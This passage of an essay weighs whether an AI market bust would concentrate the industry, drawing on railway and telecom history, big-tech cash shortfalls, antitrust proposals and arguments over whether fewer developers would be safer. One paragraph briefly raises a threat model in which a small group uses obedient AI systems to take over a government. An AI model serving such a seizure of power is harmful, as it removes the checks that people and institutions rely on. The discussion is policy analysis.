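A bust could end a developer's lead while also making the industry more concentrated. In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a crash like those of the railways could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first.

American railway building went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, and at its peak in the early 1870s took nearly 5 per cent of the country's output, according to a history in Fortune (2026). Kshirsagar writes that the railways merged after a financial panic in 1873, until seven groups of financiers held about two-thirds of the network in the early twentieth century. But the tracks lasted for decades, and farmers kept most of the benefit of cheaper transport. The telecoms crash of the early 2000s also left a few large carriers and a lot of useful fibre.

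Kshirsagar expects an AI bust to leave less behind for newcomers, because AI chips become obsolete within one to three years. Only companies with large, steady profits, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, could keep buying new ones. That estimate probably understates how long chips stay useful. Chip rents rose in 2026 even though many of the chips on the market were several years old, but rents would fall in a bust. Buildings, grid connections and turbines last much longer, and a newcomer with cash could buy them from a bankrupt owner instead of queuing for new ones. Published open-weight models would also survive, and Kshirsagar sees them as the main counterweight to the large companies.

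The likely buyers may be short of cash themselves. Investors used to be reassured that large technology companies paid for most of the boom out of profits. In testimony to the US Senate, West (2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection that these companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash. The companies also own shares in the developers and in each other's suppliers. Sharma (2026), in *Antitrust Enforcement Can Deflate the AI Bubble Before the Public Pays*, argues that these holdings could spread one company's failure to the rest, and wants competition authorities to unwind them before that happens. Baer and Wheeler (2026), in *Too little, too late*, also argue for acting early, saying that enforcement after the fact is too slow for technology markets.

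Economists disagree about how severe a bust would be, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026). Wheeler's outcome seems most likely if the bust bankrupts developers and smaller cloud companies but leaves the largest firms able to borrow. Even then, the winners would be the owners of compute, who may not have the best models. The leading country could also change. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that China could benefit in the long term.

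### Is concentration safer?

A developer with close competitors loses ground if it slows down to be careful. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic won't slow down at the frontier on its own, because it thinks the whole industry would have to. A company with a two-year lead could spend a year on testing and still be ahead. Governments would also find it easier to inspect one developer than twenty, and thieves would have fewer places to steal dangerous weights from.

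Some arithmetic supports this view. If each of five developers has an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one accident is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent

With a single developer it would be 1 per cent, unless the lack of competitors made that developer nearly five times as accident-prone.

Control of these inputs might make a lead permanent by removing the check that competitors provide. CSET warns that an industry with too few developers would become a "digital monoculture", less able to withstand surprises. If every hospital and bank used the same model, any flaw in it would affect them all at once. Customers would also lose the ability to switch providers. Fortune (2026) reported that after falling out with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models within months and said it would no longer depend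 on one provider. The Pentagon could switch only because other companies had good models, and Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had other customers.

Checks inside a company can weaken too. A leader who wants to do something dangerous or illegal currently needs the help of many engineers, any of whom might object, resign or talk to a journalist. If AI systems did the engineering, far fewer people would know. Davidson worries that a small group with obedient AI systems could take over a government and then block the trade that would let other countries catch up. Formal safeguards may not help much. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to keep the company to its public mission, but Mowshowitz reports that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

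The accident calculation leaves out this kind of deliberate abuse. It also assumes that a company with a long lead would use the time for safety, but the company could just as well use it to extend the lead, and outsiders would have little power to make it choose safety. A limit that applied to every developer would remove the commercial penalty for slowing down and still leave customers and governments with alternatives. The United States and China would both have to enforce it, and each would need a way to check what the other's developers were doing inside their buildings.
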